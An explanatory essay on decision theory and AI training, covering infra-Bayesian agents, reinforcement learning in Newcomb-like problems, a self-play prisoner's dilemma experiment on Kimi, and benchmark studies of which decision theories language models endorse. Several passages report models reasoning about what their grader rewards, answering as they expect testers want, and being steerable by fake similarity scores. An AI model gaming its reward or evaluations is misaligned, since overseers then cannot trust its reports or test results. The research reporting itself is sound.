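Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an EDT agent also takes one box, but claim that their agent does so "for the correct reason", while EDT misrepresents the causal structure and can go wrong in similar problems. The experiment can't support this claim, because EDT gives the same figures. It values one box at 10α and both at 10(1 − α) + 1, so it prefers one box when α is above 0.55. In a discussion of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, a reader suggests that the infra-Bayesian procedure is just EDT with mistaken predictions given zero probability. According to the reply, this is true in Newcomb's problem, but the two differ in counterfactual mugging, where the infra-Bayesian agent pays.

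The termite letter is better evidence for the claim. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* shows that the infra-Bayesian agent refuses to pay, because refusing is the better policy, while an EDT agent who has received the letter pays. A CDT agent also refuses but takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so of the three, only the infra-Bayesian agent does well in both problems.

This result comes from choosing a policy, which UDT also does. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that when the agent is certain how its world responds to each policy, the infra-Bayesian rule recommends exactly what UDT does. When the agent has Knightian uncertainty about several such worlds, the rule chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. So the rule's reason for taking one box does seem better than EDT's, but the worst-case part of the theory contributes nothing to that reason.

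### A full box the agent never sees

The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't always match UDT when its hypothesis has to rely on contradictions. Take Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that never errs. Suppose the agent's policy is to leave the $1,000 if it sees the million. Its hypothesis still includes a world in which the predictor expected it to take both boxes and so left Box B empty. The agent could prove the predictor wrong only if it saw a full box, which never happens in that world. No contradiction arises, so this world can determine the policy's worst-case value.

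An empty Box B is therefore the worst case for every policy. The agent takes both boxes when Box B is empty, to get the $1,000, and is indifferent about what it would do if Box B were full. A UDT agent would get $1,000,000.

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems* calls the missing condition pseudocausality. A problem fails this condition if some inferior policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the inferior policy. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* explains that the agent can accept a loss to make a bad situation impossible, as when it refuses to pay blackmail. It has trouble only when it must accept a loss to make a good situation possible.

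A little noise fixes the failure if the problem repeats. Suppose the predictor fills Box B by mistake 1% of the time when it expects the agent to take both boxes. Each mistake gives the agent a chance to leave the $1,000 and contradict the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the chance that the agent never contradicts it is 37% after 100 rounds and under 1% after 500. With enough rounds, leaving the $1,000 becomes the best policy. In a single round the noise doesn't help, because the two responses to a full box still have the same worst case.

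This limit seems tolerable for an agent that has to learn. If the agent sees a full box that its hypothesis rules out, it would normally conclude that the hypothesis is false. But the limit qualifies the suggestion in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* that infra-Bayesian theory approximates FDT. The post's stronger point is that programmers can implement infra-Bayesian theory in a learning agent, whereas FDT still lacks an agreed account of logical counterfactuals.

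### When the better-looking arm is a trap

Aryal and colleagues' other main experiment does test worst-case reasoning. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent only has to learn this. In a risky world, the arm that is more likely to give a reward also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000.

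The worst-case agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm gives a reward more often, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents start with probabilities for both. The Bayesian agents in the table always pull the arm with the highest expected reward.

| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Worst-case | 0.04 | 9.6 |
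| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Worst-case | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the worst-case agent matched a Bayesian with the right prior and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. The misinformed Bayesian hardly improved when it explored by Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the agent's current probability that it is best, and its catastrophe rate was still 0.645.

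This happens only if the prior is very wrong. The regret figures fit a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm, which lowers its average reward by 10. Once a Bayesian agent knows which arm gives a reward more often, it values that arm at 0.7 − 10r, where r is its probability that the world is risky. The other arm is worth 0.3, so the agent avoids the trap whenever r is above 0.04. If the designer had set the prior probability of a risky world at 5% instead of 1%, the agent would have avoided the trap without a worst-case rule.

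Both agents also had the true world among their hypotheses. The experiment shows that a worst-case rule can protect an agent that assigns the wrong probabilities to those hypotheses, but Kosoy and Appel were motivated by the concern that the true hypothesis might be missing. If the worst-case agent's hypotheses had not included traps, it would have had no reason to avoid one.

### The price of caution

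In mostly safe worlds, the worst-case agent's median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's, because the agent was avoiding a trap that usually wasn't there. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds an average of 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such pulls.

The Bayesian agent expected 1% of worlds to be risky in both settings, so the same agent did well in safe worlds and badly in risky ones. The cautious agent did 600 better than the Bayesian in the risky setting and about 39 worse in the safe one. If these medians are a fair guide to the averages, caution is better on average when more than about 6% of worlds are risky. But a designer who knew whether the risk was above 6% could give the agent that probability and wouldn't need the worst-case rule.

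Infra-Bayesian agents don't have to plan for every conceivable disaster, because they can have a prior over hypotheses and apply the worst case only within each one. A hypothesis under which everyone dies whatever the agent does lowers the value of every policy equally, so it has no effect on the choice. A disaster that the agent could make slightly less likely is harder to dismiss. If the agent has no probability for it, that disaster may always be the worst case, and the agent may give up a great deal to reduce the risk slightly.

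The designer must therefore decide how wide a range of possibilities the rule should consider. In the example with changing arms, the limits on each arm's chances took the place of a prior. If both chances could be anything from 0 to 1, each arm would have a worst case of 0 and the rule would not favour either. With the original limits, the agent keeps pulling the second arm even if the first has paid more for 1,000 rounds. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary might be making the first arm look attractive. The defence is sound if there may be an adversary, but otherwise the agent is ignoring good evidence.

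Their program handles only problems with a few hypotheses and no lasting state, so an action never changes the situation the agent faces next. They also acknowledge that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### A wrong world or a wrong goal

The trap resembles extremal Goodhart, because an arm can look better in most of the data and still be disastrous in rare conditions. But the loss of 1,000 is part of the agent's reward, so the agent has the right goal but uncertain beliefs about the world. If the designer had left that loss out of the reward, the worst-case agent would have pulled the trapped arm as readily as a Bayesian, because the trap would not have lowered its reward.

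A designer could try to extend the method by putting several candidate goals in the set and having the agent maximise the worst result among them. This would help only if one of the candidates counted the hidden loss. A quantilizer requires a trusted distribution of actions instead of a list of candidate goals.

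## Which decision theory reinforcement learning rewards

Aryal and colleagues wrote a decision rule into their agent's program, but most AI developers don't. They train a system by reinforcement learning, and it may follow a decision theory that nobody chose, or no consistent theory. The developers still choose the reward and the training algorithm, which largely determine how the system behaves towards predictors and copies.

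### When the environment responds to the policy

Suppose a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. Careful driving will probably do better, because it prevents accidents and makes trips only slightly longer. But if the manufacturer then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, people will learn that they can cut in front of them. Trips become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

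Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, use this example to introduce the Newcomb-like decision process. In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the next state and the reward depend on the current state s and the action a. In a Newcomb-like decision process, they can also depend directly on the policy π:

next state s′ = T(s, a, π)

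reward = R(s, a, s′, π)

Both functions may involve chance. The environment can respond to the policy's probabilities as well as to the action the agent happens to draw.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has one state and small payoffs. If the policy takes one box with probability p, Box B contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. The other box always contains 5. The average rewards are

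one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

A policy that takes one box with probability p earns an average of p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p. Always taking one box therefore earns 10 and always taking both earns 5, yet for any fixed p, taking both earns 5 more than taking one.

A value-based learner estimates the return from each action and favours the action with the highest estimate. At p = 0.9, it estimates 9 for taking one box and 14 for taking both, so it takes both more often. At p = 0.1, the estimates are 1 and 6, so it keeps shifting towards taking both. Its average reward falls from 9.5 to 5.5 between these points and ends near 5.

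### Where a value-based learner can settle

Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose actions are all still the best available once the environment has responded to the policy. The result assumes that the learner eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimates, and that if its policy settles, its estimates approach the true values under that policy. If another action were better, its estimate would eventually exceed those of the policy's actions, and the learner would abandon the policy. Always taking one box isn't ratifiable, so such a learner will never settle on it.

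The condition on the estimates holds for Q-learning and other common methods if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the learner keeps trying every action, and its learning rates are suitable. A learner that stops exploring must still find the actions it keeps taking equally good, but it may never discover that another action is better. For example, it might keep taking one box because it stopped taking both before it learned how much that pays.

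At least one ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the agent's policy. Continuity seems a reasonable assumption for many predictors. For example, a predictor that estimates an agent's action probabilities by running its code many times will respond gradually as those probabilities change. But the learner may not be able to reach the ratifiable policy. In Death in Damascus, that policy is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it never chooses between the cities with equal probability and never settles on a policy.

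A softmax learner does better here, because its probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version in which escaping Death is worth 10, dying in Damascus 0 and dying in Aleppo 5. If q is the probability of going to Aleppo, then Aleppo is worth 10 − 5q and Damascus 10q. These are equal at q = 2/3, which is also the best policy and earns about 6.7 on average. The learner reliably found this policy as long as it became greedier slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which the softmax learner drifts away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close, and they prove that its policy almost surely does not converge.

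Bell and colleagues' last example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses each move with the same probability as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. An agent that always played rock would always draw, but switching to paper would then win, so this policy isn't ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which loses 3 per game on average. In simulations, the learners kept cycling through the moves. Bell and colleagues conjecture that the learners never settle on a policy.

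### What the update leaves out

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Bell and colleagues left these for future work, but calculus shows what to expect in their version of Newcomb's problem. The average reward, 5 + 5p, rises by 5 for each unit of p. That slope is the sum of two parts:

[10p − (10p + 5)] + [p · 10 + (1 − p) · 10] = −5 + 10 = 5

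The first part compares the two actions under the present forecast. The second is the gain from a better forecast as p rises. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, draws actions from the current policy and reinforces each according to its reward. It therefore estimates only the first part and lowers p, even though raising p would yield more reward. In the discussion under *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 post about training a language model, commenters work through a similar case and conclude that REINFORCE and related methods learn to take both boxes.

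The algorithm holds the forecast fixed while comparing actions, as a CDT agent does. One participant prefers to describe the algorithm as EDT with a tickle defence, because once the policy is known, the action provides no further evidence about the forecast. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

The result depends on what the predictor forecasts. If it forecasts the action itself and is right 90% of the time, whatever the policy, taking one box averages 9 and taking both averages 0.1 × 10 + 5 = 6, so the same learner takes one box. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can draw its actions unpredictably while anyone with its code can work out the probabilities. These algorithms therefore produce CDT behaviour only in some Newcomb problems, those where the forecast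 responds to the policy but not to the particular action drawn from it.

An algorithm that scored whole policies would instead keep a policy with p = 0.6, which earns 8, over one with p = 0.4, which earns 7. Bell and colleagues mention methods that learn to predict a policy's total reward, though they don't know how practical these would be. Participants in the Kimi discussion suggest evolution strategies, which make random changes to a network's weights and favour the versions that score well.

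### When an overseer gives the reward

In these examples the reward is whatever the boxes contain. In practice a person or another model often judges the agent's behaviour and sets the reward, and that judge may have a decision theory too. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asks which theory then governs the agent's behaviour.

In his model, an overseer sees the agent's action a and perhaps some observation o of the world, and gives a reward R equal to her estimate of the utility U. An EDT overseer estimates U as E(U | a, o), and a CDT overseer as E(U | do(a), o). The agent has its own decision theory, and maximises E(R | a) if it follows EDT or E(R | do(a)) if it follows CDT.

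In Newcomb's problem with the usual payoffs and a 90% accurate predictor, an overseer who sees how much money the agent ends up with has nothing left to estimate, so both kinds of overseer give the same reward. The agent's choice then depends on its own decision theory, so an EDT agent takes one box and a CDT agent takes both.

Now suppose the overseer sees only how many boxes the agent took. An EDT overseer gives $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. Any agent that wants the larger reward will take one box, because its action now causes the reward directly. If a CDT overseer thinks Box B is full with probability p, she gives $1,000,000 · p for one box and $1,000 more for both, so such an agent will take both.

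| Agent and overseer | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|
| EDT agent, EDT overseer | One box | One box |
| EDT agent, CDT overseer | One box | Both boxes |
| CDT agent, EDT overseer | Both boxes | One box |
| CDT agent, CDT overseer | Both boxes | Both boxes |

Once the agent has acted, the CDT overseer agrees that one-boxers have averaged $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. But if she bases rewards on those averages, the agent will learn to take one box. To teach it to take both boxes, which she considers rational, she has to base rewards on figures she considers inaccurate.

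Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to determine the agent's choices should have her give the reward before she learns the outcome. This makes the reward less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. His analysis covers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, and it leaves out the logical link between copies of the agent, though he expects the results to hold more generally.

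Some current models may resemble his agent. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, and has found that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about this. Mallen (2026), in *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, argues that such models will probably follow CDT. A model that gave up reward in one episode because similar models might do the same in others would score worse, and training would remove the habit. A reward-seeking model also has no motive to hide its real theory until training ends, since it cares only about the current episode. Mallen allows that such a model might change its theory after long reflection, and that it might endorse EDT in conversation if it expected a reward for doing so.

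### Training Kimi against itself

In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reported an experiment on whether the pressure towards CDT behaviour also changes a model's statements about decision theory. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against another instance of itself. Each instance scored 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 (10 in some prompts) and the cooperator scored −1.

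In one of the 32 prompts, two stallholders at a fair decide whether to hold or slash their prices. In another, each instance writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the problem.

At each training step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. Each answer's grade was its average score against the other 15. The algorithm then reinforced the answer according to its grade minus the group's average grade. Suppose that a share c of a large group cooperates. With the standard payoffs, the grades are

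defector: 2c + 0 · (1 − c) = 2c

cooperator: 1 · c − 1 · (1 − c) = 2c − 1

group average: c(2c − 1) + (1 − c)(2c) = c

| Share cooperating | Cooperator's grade | Defector's grade | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

When a group's 16 answers include both cooperators and defectors, the defectors beat the group's average by c and the cooperators fall short of it by 1 − c. Training therefore reinforces defection at every such step, while the average falls from 1 towards 0. If all 16 answers agree, every grade equals the average and nothing changes.

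Training converged after 70 steps. On the stallholder prompt, Kimi at first reasoned that its copy would match whatever it did, and held its price. By the end of training, it noted that the other vendor was the same model but concluded that slashing its price was better whatever the other vendor did.

EDT doesn't always recommend cooperating here. If Kimi is sure that it either always cooperates or always defects, then cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 0. But if it considers every probability of cooperating equally likely, its estimate of the probability that its copy cooperates rises only to 2/3 if it cooperates and falls only to 1/3 if it defects. Cooperating is then worth 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 and defecting is worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so an EDT agent defects. An agent that knew its exact probability of cooperating would also defect, because its own choice would tell it nothing new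 about its copy. The training algorithm is effectively in the same position as that agent, since all 16 answers come from the same model.

### What changed outside the games

The experimenters asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct. After training, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT. They also gave it the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, a decision theory benchmark. Twenty-four answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had favoured only EDT. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, Kimi said yes in none of the samples before training and in 18 of 20 after.

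Kimi may have become more selfish as well as more inclined towards CDT. *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, 2025) found that a language model trained to maximise its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent then behaved more selfishly in unrelated tasks. Selfishness could explain many of Kimi's 24 changed answers, because 14 concerned copies, stag hunts (games in which cooperating is worthwhile only if others do too) or other situations with several parties. But seven concerned predictors and three were abstract, and a selfish agent has no special reason to take both boxes. These ten answers are better evidence that Kimi's views about decision theory changed, though the sample is small. Kimi may also simply have associated defecting with CDT, since people usually discuss the two together.

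The experimenters say they have shown only that the effect is possible. They chose a very simple environment and a design that would make the effect easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that developers would train a commercial model on such direct copies of the twin dilemma. More realistic training with several agents might involve far more steps but a much weaker and noisier push towards CDT. Developers might also be able to override the effect easily by training for the views they want. The experimenters have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

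They also discuss possible defences. A model could choose the policy it would want all its instances to follow. With the standard payoffs, that policy is always to cooperate, so training would have no defections to reinforce. But if defecting against a cooperator paid 4 instead of 2, cooperating with probability c would give an average payoff of 3c − 2c², which is highest at c = 0.75. Even a model that followed the best common policy would then defect a quarter of the time, and training would reinforce those defections.

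### Whether the grade is a failing proxy

Defectors' raw grades are 1 higher than cooperators', and subtracting the group average from both only reduces noise, leaving that difference unchanged. The subtraction therefore does not explain why training lowers the model's average reward, although some participants in the discussion suspected it did. Another objected that training with this effect must have gone badly wrong.

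Whether the grade is a bad proxy depends on the goal. If the goal is to do well against a fixed opponent, the grade works. A defector scores 1.8 against the earlier version of Kimi that cooperated 90% of the time, while a cooperator scores 0.8, so training did make Kimi a stronger player. One reply compares this to chess, where a program can improve without winning more often against itself.

If the goal is for copies to do well together, the grade fails as Goodhart's law predicts. Within each group, defecting causes an answer to score higher. But the update changes the model that produces all the answers, so the next group contains fewer cooperative answers to exploit. The monetary targets of the 1970s failed in a similar way.

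### Rewarding the joint result

Developers could instead reward each answer with the sum of both players' scores, which is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does. The grades become

cooperator: 2c + 1 · (1 − c) = 1 + c

defector: 1 · c + 0 · (1 − c) = c

Cooperators are now ahead by 1 whatever the others do, and training pushes c towards 1.

An experiment with both kinds of reward supports this. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from several families to play repeated games against themselves. When each player's reward was its own score, all the models came to play greedily. In one game, two players exchange messages and then divide coins that are worth 10 each to one player and 1 to the other. Against themselves, models trained on their own scores averaged 27.5 per round, while those trained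 on the sum of both players' scores averaged 49.9, close to the maximum. But when the two kinds of model played each other, the cooperative ones got 17.5 and the greedy ones 50.6.

Piche and colleagues got better protection from the Advantage Alignment algorithm, which favours actions that help the other player when the agent has done well so far and actions that hurt the other player when the agent has done badly. In the same game, models trained this way averaged 41.6 with one another. Against greedy models they averaged 26.2, while the greedy models got 30.0. Two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play.

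Rewarding the sum of both twins' rewards changes what the agent does, but not necessarily its decision theory. A reply under Mallen's post points out that a CDT agent that wants the highest total will cooperate with its twin. Schwarz's CDT agent, which cares about its twin as much as itself, does the same. Newcomb's problem has no second player, so using the sum makes no difference there, and a policy-gradient learner would still learn to take both boxes when the forecast depends on its policy.

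Rewarding the sum might still change which theory a model endorses. A participant in the Kimi discussion argues that language models have mostly learned to link cooperation between copies to EDT, FDT and UDT, so reinforcing cooperation could strengthen support for those theories, just as reinforcing defection strengthened support for CDT. It isn't obvious which outcome developers should want. The experimenters suggest that CDT could make some takeover strategies harder for misaligned models, but could also make conflicts between a company's own agents more likely. Training Kimi on the same 32 prompts with the summed reward would test whether its stated views also follow its behaviour when it learns to cooperate.

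## How language models answer Newcomb-like questions

The Kimi experimenters measured a change in the model's views with DTBench, a test that other researchers had already built. It has 537 multiple-choice questions about predictors and copies. The 130 attitude questions ask for the model's own verdict on matters that theorists dispute. The other 407, the capability questions, have agreed answers and test whether a model understands the theories. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, a second expert checked the agreed answers, and random guessing would score 40%.

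A capability question might describe a case and ask what CDT would recommend. For the termite letter, the correct answer would be "refuse to pay", even if the model thinks CDT is wrong. An attitude question asks what the agent should do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, quotes an answer to an attitude question about a version of the letter problem in which the agent can pay $100 million and a scandal would cost it $150 million. Answering "pay" counts as agreeing with EDT, and "refuse" as agreeing with CDT.

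Some attitude questions also measure other things. In an example quoted in the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Anthropic model, an AI assistant checks a program and notices that the program will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT. Asked four times whether the assistant must warn the programmer, Claude Opus 4.7 answered "No" each time. That counts as the CDT answer, but it may only reflect a view that a warning wasn't obligatory.

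### Skill at applying the theories

In August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 capability questions correctly, missing about eight.

The capability questions make up 20% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which measures how well models reason about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof. Another 60% depends on how closely a model's ratings of 1,461 arguments, some about decision theory, match experts' ratings. The last 20% depends on consistency, such as never giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Claude Opus 5 scored highest overall, at 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. The best models are still well below the ceiling on the other two tests, so a model can correctly identify what each theory recommends and still be poor at evaluating arguments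 about which theory is right.

DTBench can measure little further progress in skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, has no section on decision theory.

### What the models favour

Models that do better on the capability questions tend to reject CDT's answers to the attitude questions more often. The correlation is 0.8 across all the models tested and 0.78 when Anthropic's models are left out. It is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and about 0.55 among OpenAI's.

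Stronger models don't describe themselves as preferring EDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in 100 of 100 samples when asked which decision theory is correct. DTBench can't easily detect a preference for FDT over EDT, because EDT, FDT and UDT give the same answer to nearly all of its questions. It has a few cases like Parfit's driver and the blackmail letter, where EDT differs from the updateless theories, and very few like the smoking lesion, where defenders of EDT dispute what their theory recommends. There are tentative plans to add questions that measure updatelessness separately.

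Anthropic looked for FDT in the reasoning that Mythos 5 wrote before answering. In 102 transcripts, the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. This is fairly good evidence that Mythos 5 leans towards FDT, although it relies on the model's own reading of what FDT recommends, which no expert had checked.

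The evidence for Opus 4.7 is weaker. One of the benchmark's authors reviewed 17 attitude questions on which the model didn't fully agree with EDT, excluding those that also measure something else. In 13 of them, EDT and FDT recommend the same thing, so the model departed from both. Updatelessness could explain its answer in only two.

The results of an informal test in early 2026 also fit FDT better than its rivals. Seven models from different companies all took one box in Newcomb's problem, and the six that gave an answer on the smoking lesion all chose to smoke. CDT recommends smoking but taking both boxes, while the simplest version of EDT recommends taking one box but not smoking. However, many people who have never heard of FDT would give the same two answers as the models.

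### Why stronger models reject CDT

One possible explanation is that better reasoning leads models away from CDT. Anthropic found that its models agreed with EDT more often when they had longer to think, as one would expect if the preference came from reasoning. The benchmark paper reports that the same comparison is too noisy to be very informative for the most recent models, because extra thinking hardly improves their capability scores.

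The paper also tests the possibility that all models have the same bias towards EDT and the stronger ones are merely better at working out which answer EDT favours. If so, a model's skill on questions about a particular scenario should be enough to predict its attitude to that scenario. But the model's overall skill still helped to predict its attitude, so this can't be the whole explanation.

But skill doesn't have this effect on people. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31% of philosophers favoured one box and 39% favoured two. Among the 48 decision theorists in the main sample, 21% favoured one and 73% favoured two. Those experts can presumably work out what CDT and EDT recommend at least as well as the models can, so something other than understanding the theories must account for the difference, unless the models' answers reflect something that most specialists have missed.

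The text that models learn from may explain why they endorse one-boxing. A commenter on *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing* noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega" and framed the problem in terms of "CDT" and "EDT". People write that way on LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular, whereas most philosophers wouldn't call the predictor Omega. But the post's author was surprised that none of the models mentioned timeless, updateless or functional decision theory (FDT), which LessWrong's writers tend to prefer. The explanation fits the newer models better, since they name FDT every time.

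Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes a broader test with a similar result. The philosopher David Freeborn gave the PhilPapers questionnaire to various models and found that they often agreed with one another where philosophers disagree. The models' answers tended to match the views of "Bayesian rationalists" and effective altruists. He suggests training data and developers' standing instructions as possible causes.

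A variation on Newcomb's problem gives a better idea of whether a model is reasoning or repeating a familiar verdict. In the informal test, the models also had to say whether they would change their answer if the prize in Box B were $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a 99% accurate predictor, one box is then worth

0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991

and both boxes are worth

$1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001 ≈ $1,010

EDT and FDT therefore recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to both. Grok calculated the two figures correctly but still took one box, which no theory in this comparison recommends. Claude also stayed with one box, arguing that the predictor was reliable, but taking one box is right only if the predictor's accuracy is above 99.95%.

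Training text alone doesn't explain why the preference grows with skill. Stronger models may learn more from that text, or developers may have changed what they train on. Among Anthropic's flagship models, rejection of CDT correlates as closely with release date as with skill (0.97 in both cases), so the data can't separate the effect of greater ability from that of other changes the company made over time.

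Models may also give the answer they think someone expects. In the answer Anthropic quotes, Mythos 5 recognised the letter problem, named a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares as its source, recalled that they recommend refusing, and wrote that "No" was the expected answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choice. The trained version of Kimi also changed its verdict when the question mentioned LessWrong. It usually called cooperating with a twin irrational, but when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma, it did not say yes in any of 20 samples.

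Deference can also favour CDT. One tester reports that Claude Fable 5 took both boxes under his default wording, but took one when he told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. Deference to philosophers would therefore hide a preference for one-boxing. The report doesn't show whether the model defers to its developer instead. It is also hard to reconcile with the 100 samples in which Fable named FDT. An agent that followed FDT would have taken one box under either wording, so at least one of these answers is a poor guide to what the model would do.

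Some people suspect that multi-agent training, in which models learn to work with other models, makes them less favourable to CDT. In the Kimi experiment, however, rewarding each copy for its own score made the model more favourable to CDT. The suspicion is more plausible if developers mostly reward agents for working together, but outsiders can't see how much multi-agent training companies do or how they score it.

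Training text has the most direct support of these explanations, because it accounts for the models' vocabulary as well as their verdicts. Better reasoning may also contribute, since applying a theory to an unfamiliar case requires understanding it.

### Cooperating with a similar player

While all of this concerns what models say about decisions, Kundu and colleagues studied what models choose when playing for points. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

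The experimenters told each model to maximise its own points. They also told it that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, that the other agent had the same information, and that the two were independently maximising their own totals. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The experimenters took ten samples of each decision and set reasoning effort to low where they could.

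A player might treat the score as the probability s that the other agent will make the same choice, and assume that the other agent will otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 0.5. A CDT agent would defect regardless of the score.

| Model | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%, and reach full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
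| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then falls back to 0% at higher scores |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rises |

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, so the score changed the behaviour of the six models in the first row. Their written reasoning suggests that they changed for their own benefit, since it often cited the likelihood that similar players would choose alike and hardly ever the players' combined total. Given a score of 100%, GPT-5.4 mini instead reasoned that defecting is better whatever the other player does, and that an identical player would see this and defect too.

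Changing the payoffs tests whether the models were calculating. If each player gets 3 more points whenever the other cooperates, mutual cooperation earns each player 5 points and the break-even score falls from 50% to 20%. With 7 extra points, mutual cooperation earns 9 and the break-even score is about 11%. Under these payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated nearly all the time once the score passed a threshold of 10% to 30%. Gemini also switched more sharply when it had more time to reason. These results are better evidence than a questionnaire would provide that some models act on correlations they don't cause. They don't show whether the models follow EDT or FDT, because a score for similar reasoning is a reason to cooperate under both theories.

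The models' cooperation is also fragile. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the players differed, Gemma cooperated only at a difference of 0%, and Claude Haiku never cooperated. In a three-player game, Claude Haiku stopped cooperating, and DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated at most 42% of the time. Some caution is reasonable with three players, because two independent co-players who each match with probability 0.5 will both match only a quarter of the time. The study mostly used smaller or cheaper models at low effort, so it doesn't show how Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would play.

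DTBench's capability questions involve faithful predictions or near copies, so doing well on them doesn't show that a model can recognise a bad proxy. Kundu and colleagues varied how good a proxy the similarity score was for whether two agents would choose alike. They told five of the models that the score came from one of ten tests, including random coin tosses and die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Given random scores, Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated much as they did when the score came from a test of moral reasoning.

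The experimenters then had the models play one another using measured similarity scores. The first measure was how often two models gave the same answers to a very hard academic exam. These scores were low, and the models earned an average of 1.02 points each, barely more than they would get from mutual defection. When each model instead read the other's exam answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself, it gave much higher scores, and the average rose to 1.62 points. The inflated scores helped here because most of the models responded by cooperating. But a model that cooperates because of such a score gets nothing if its opponent defects regardless, and Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use made-up scores to manipulate deployed agents.
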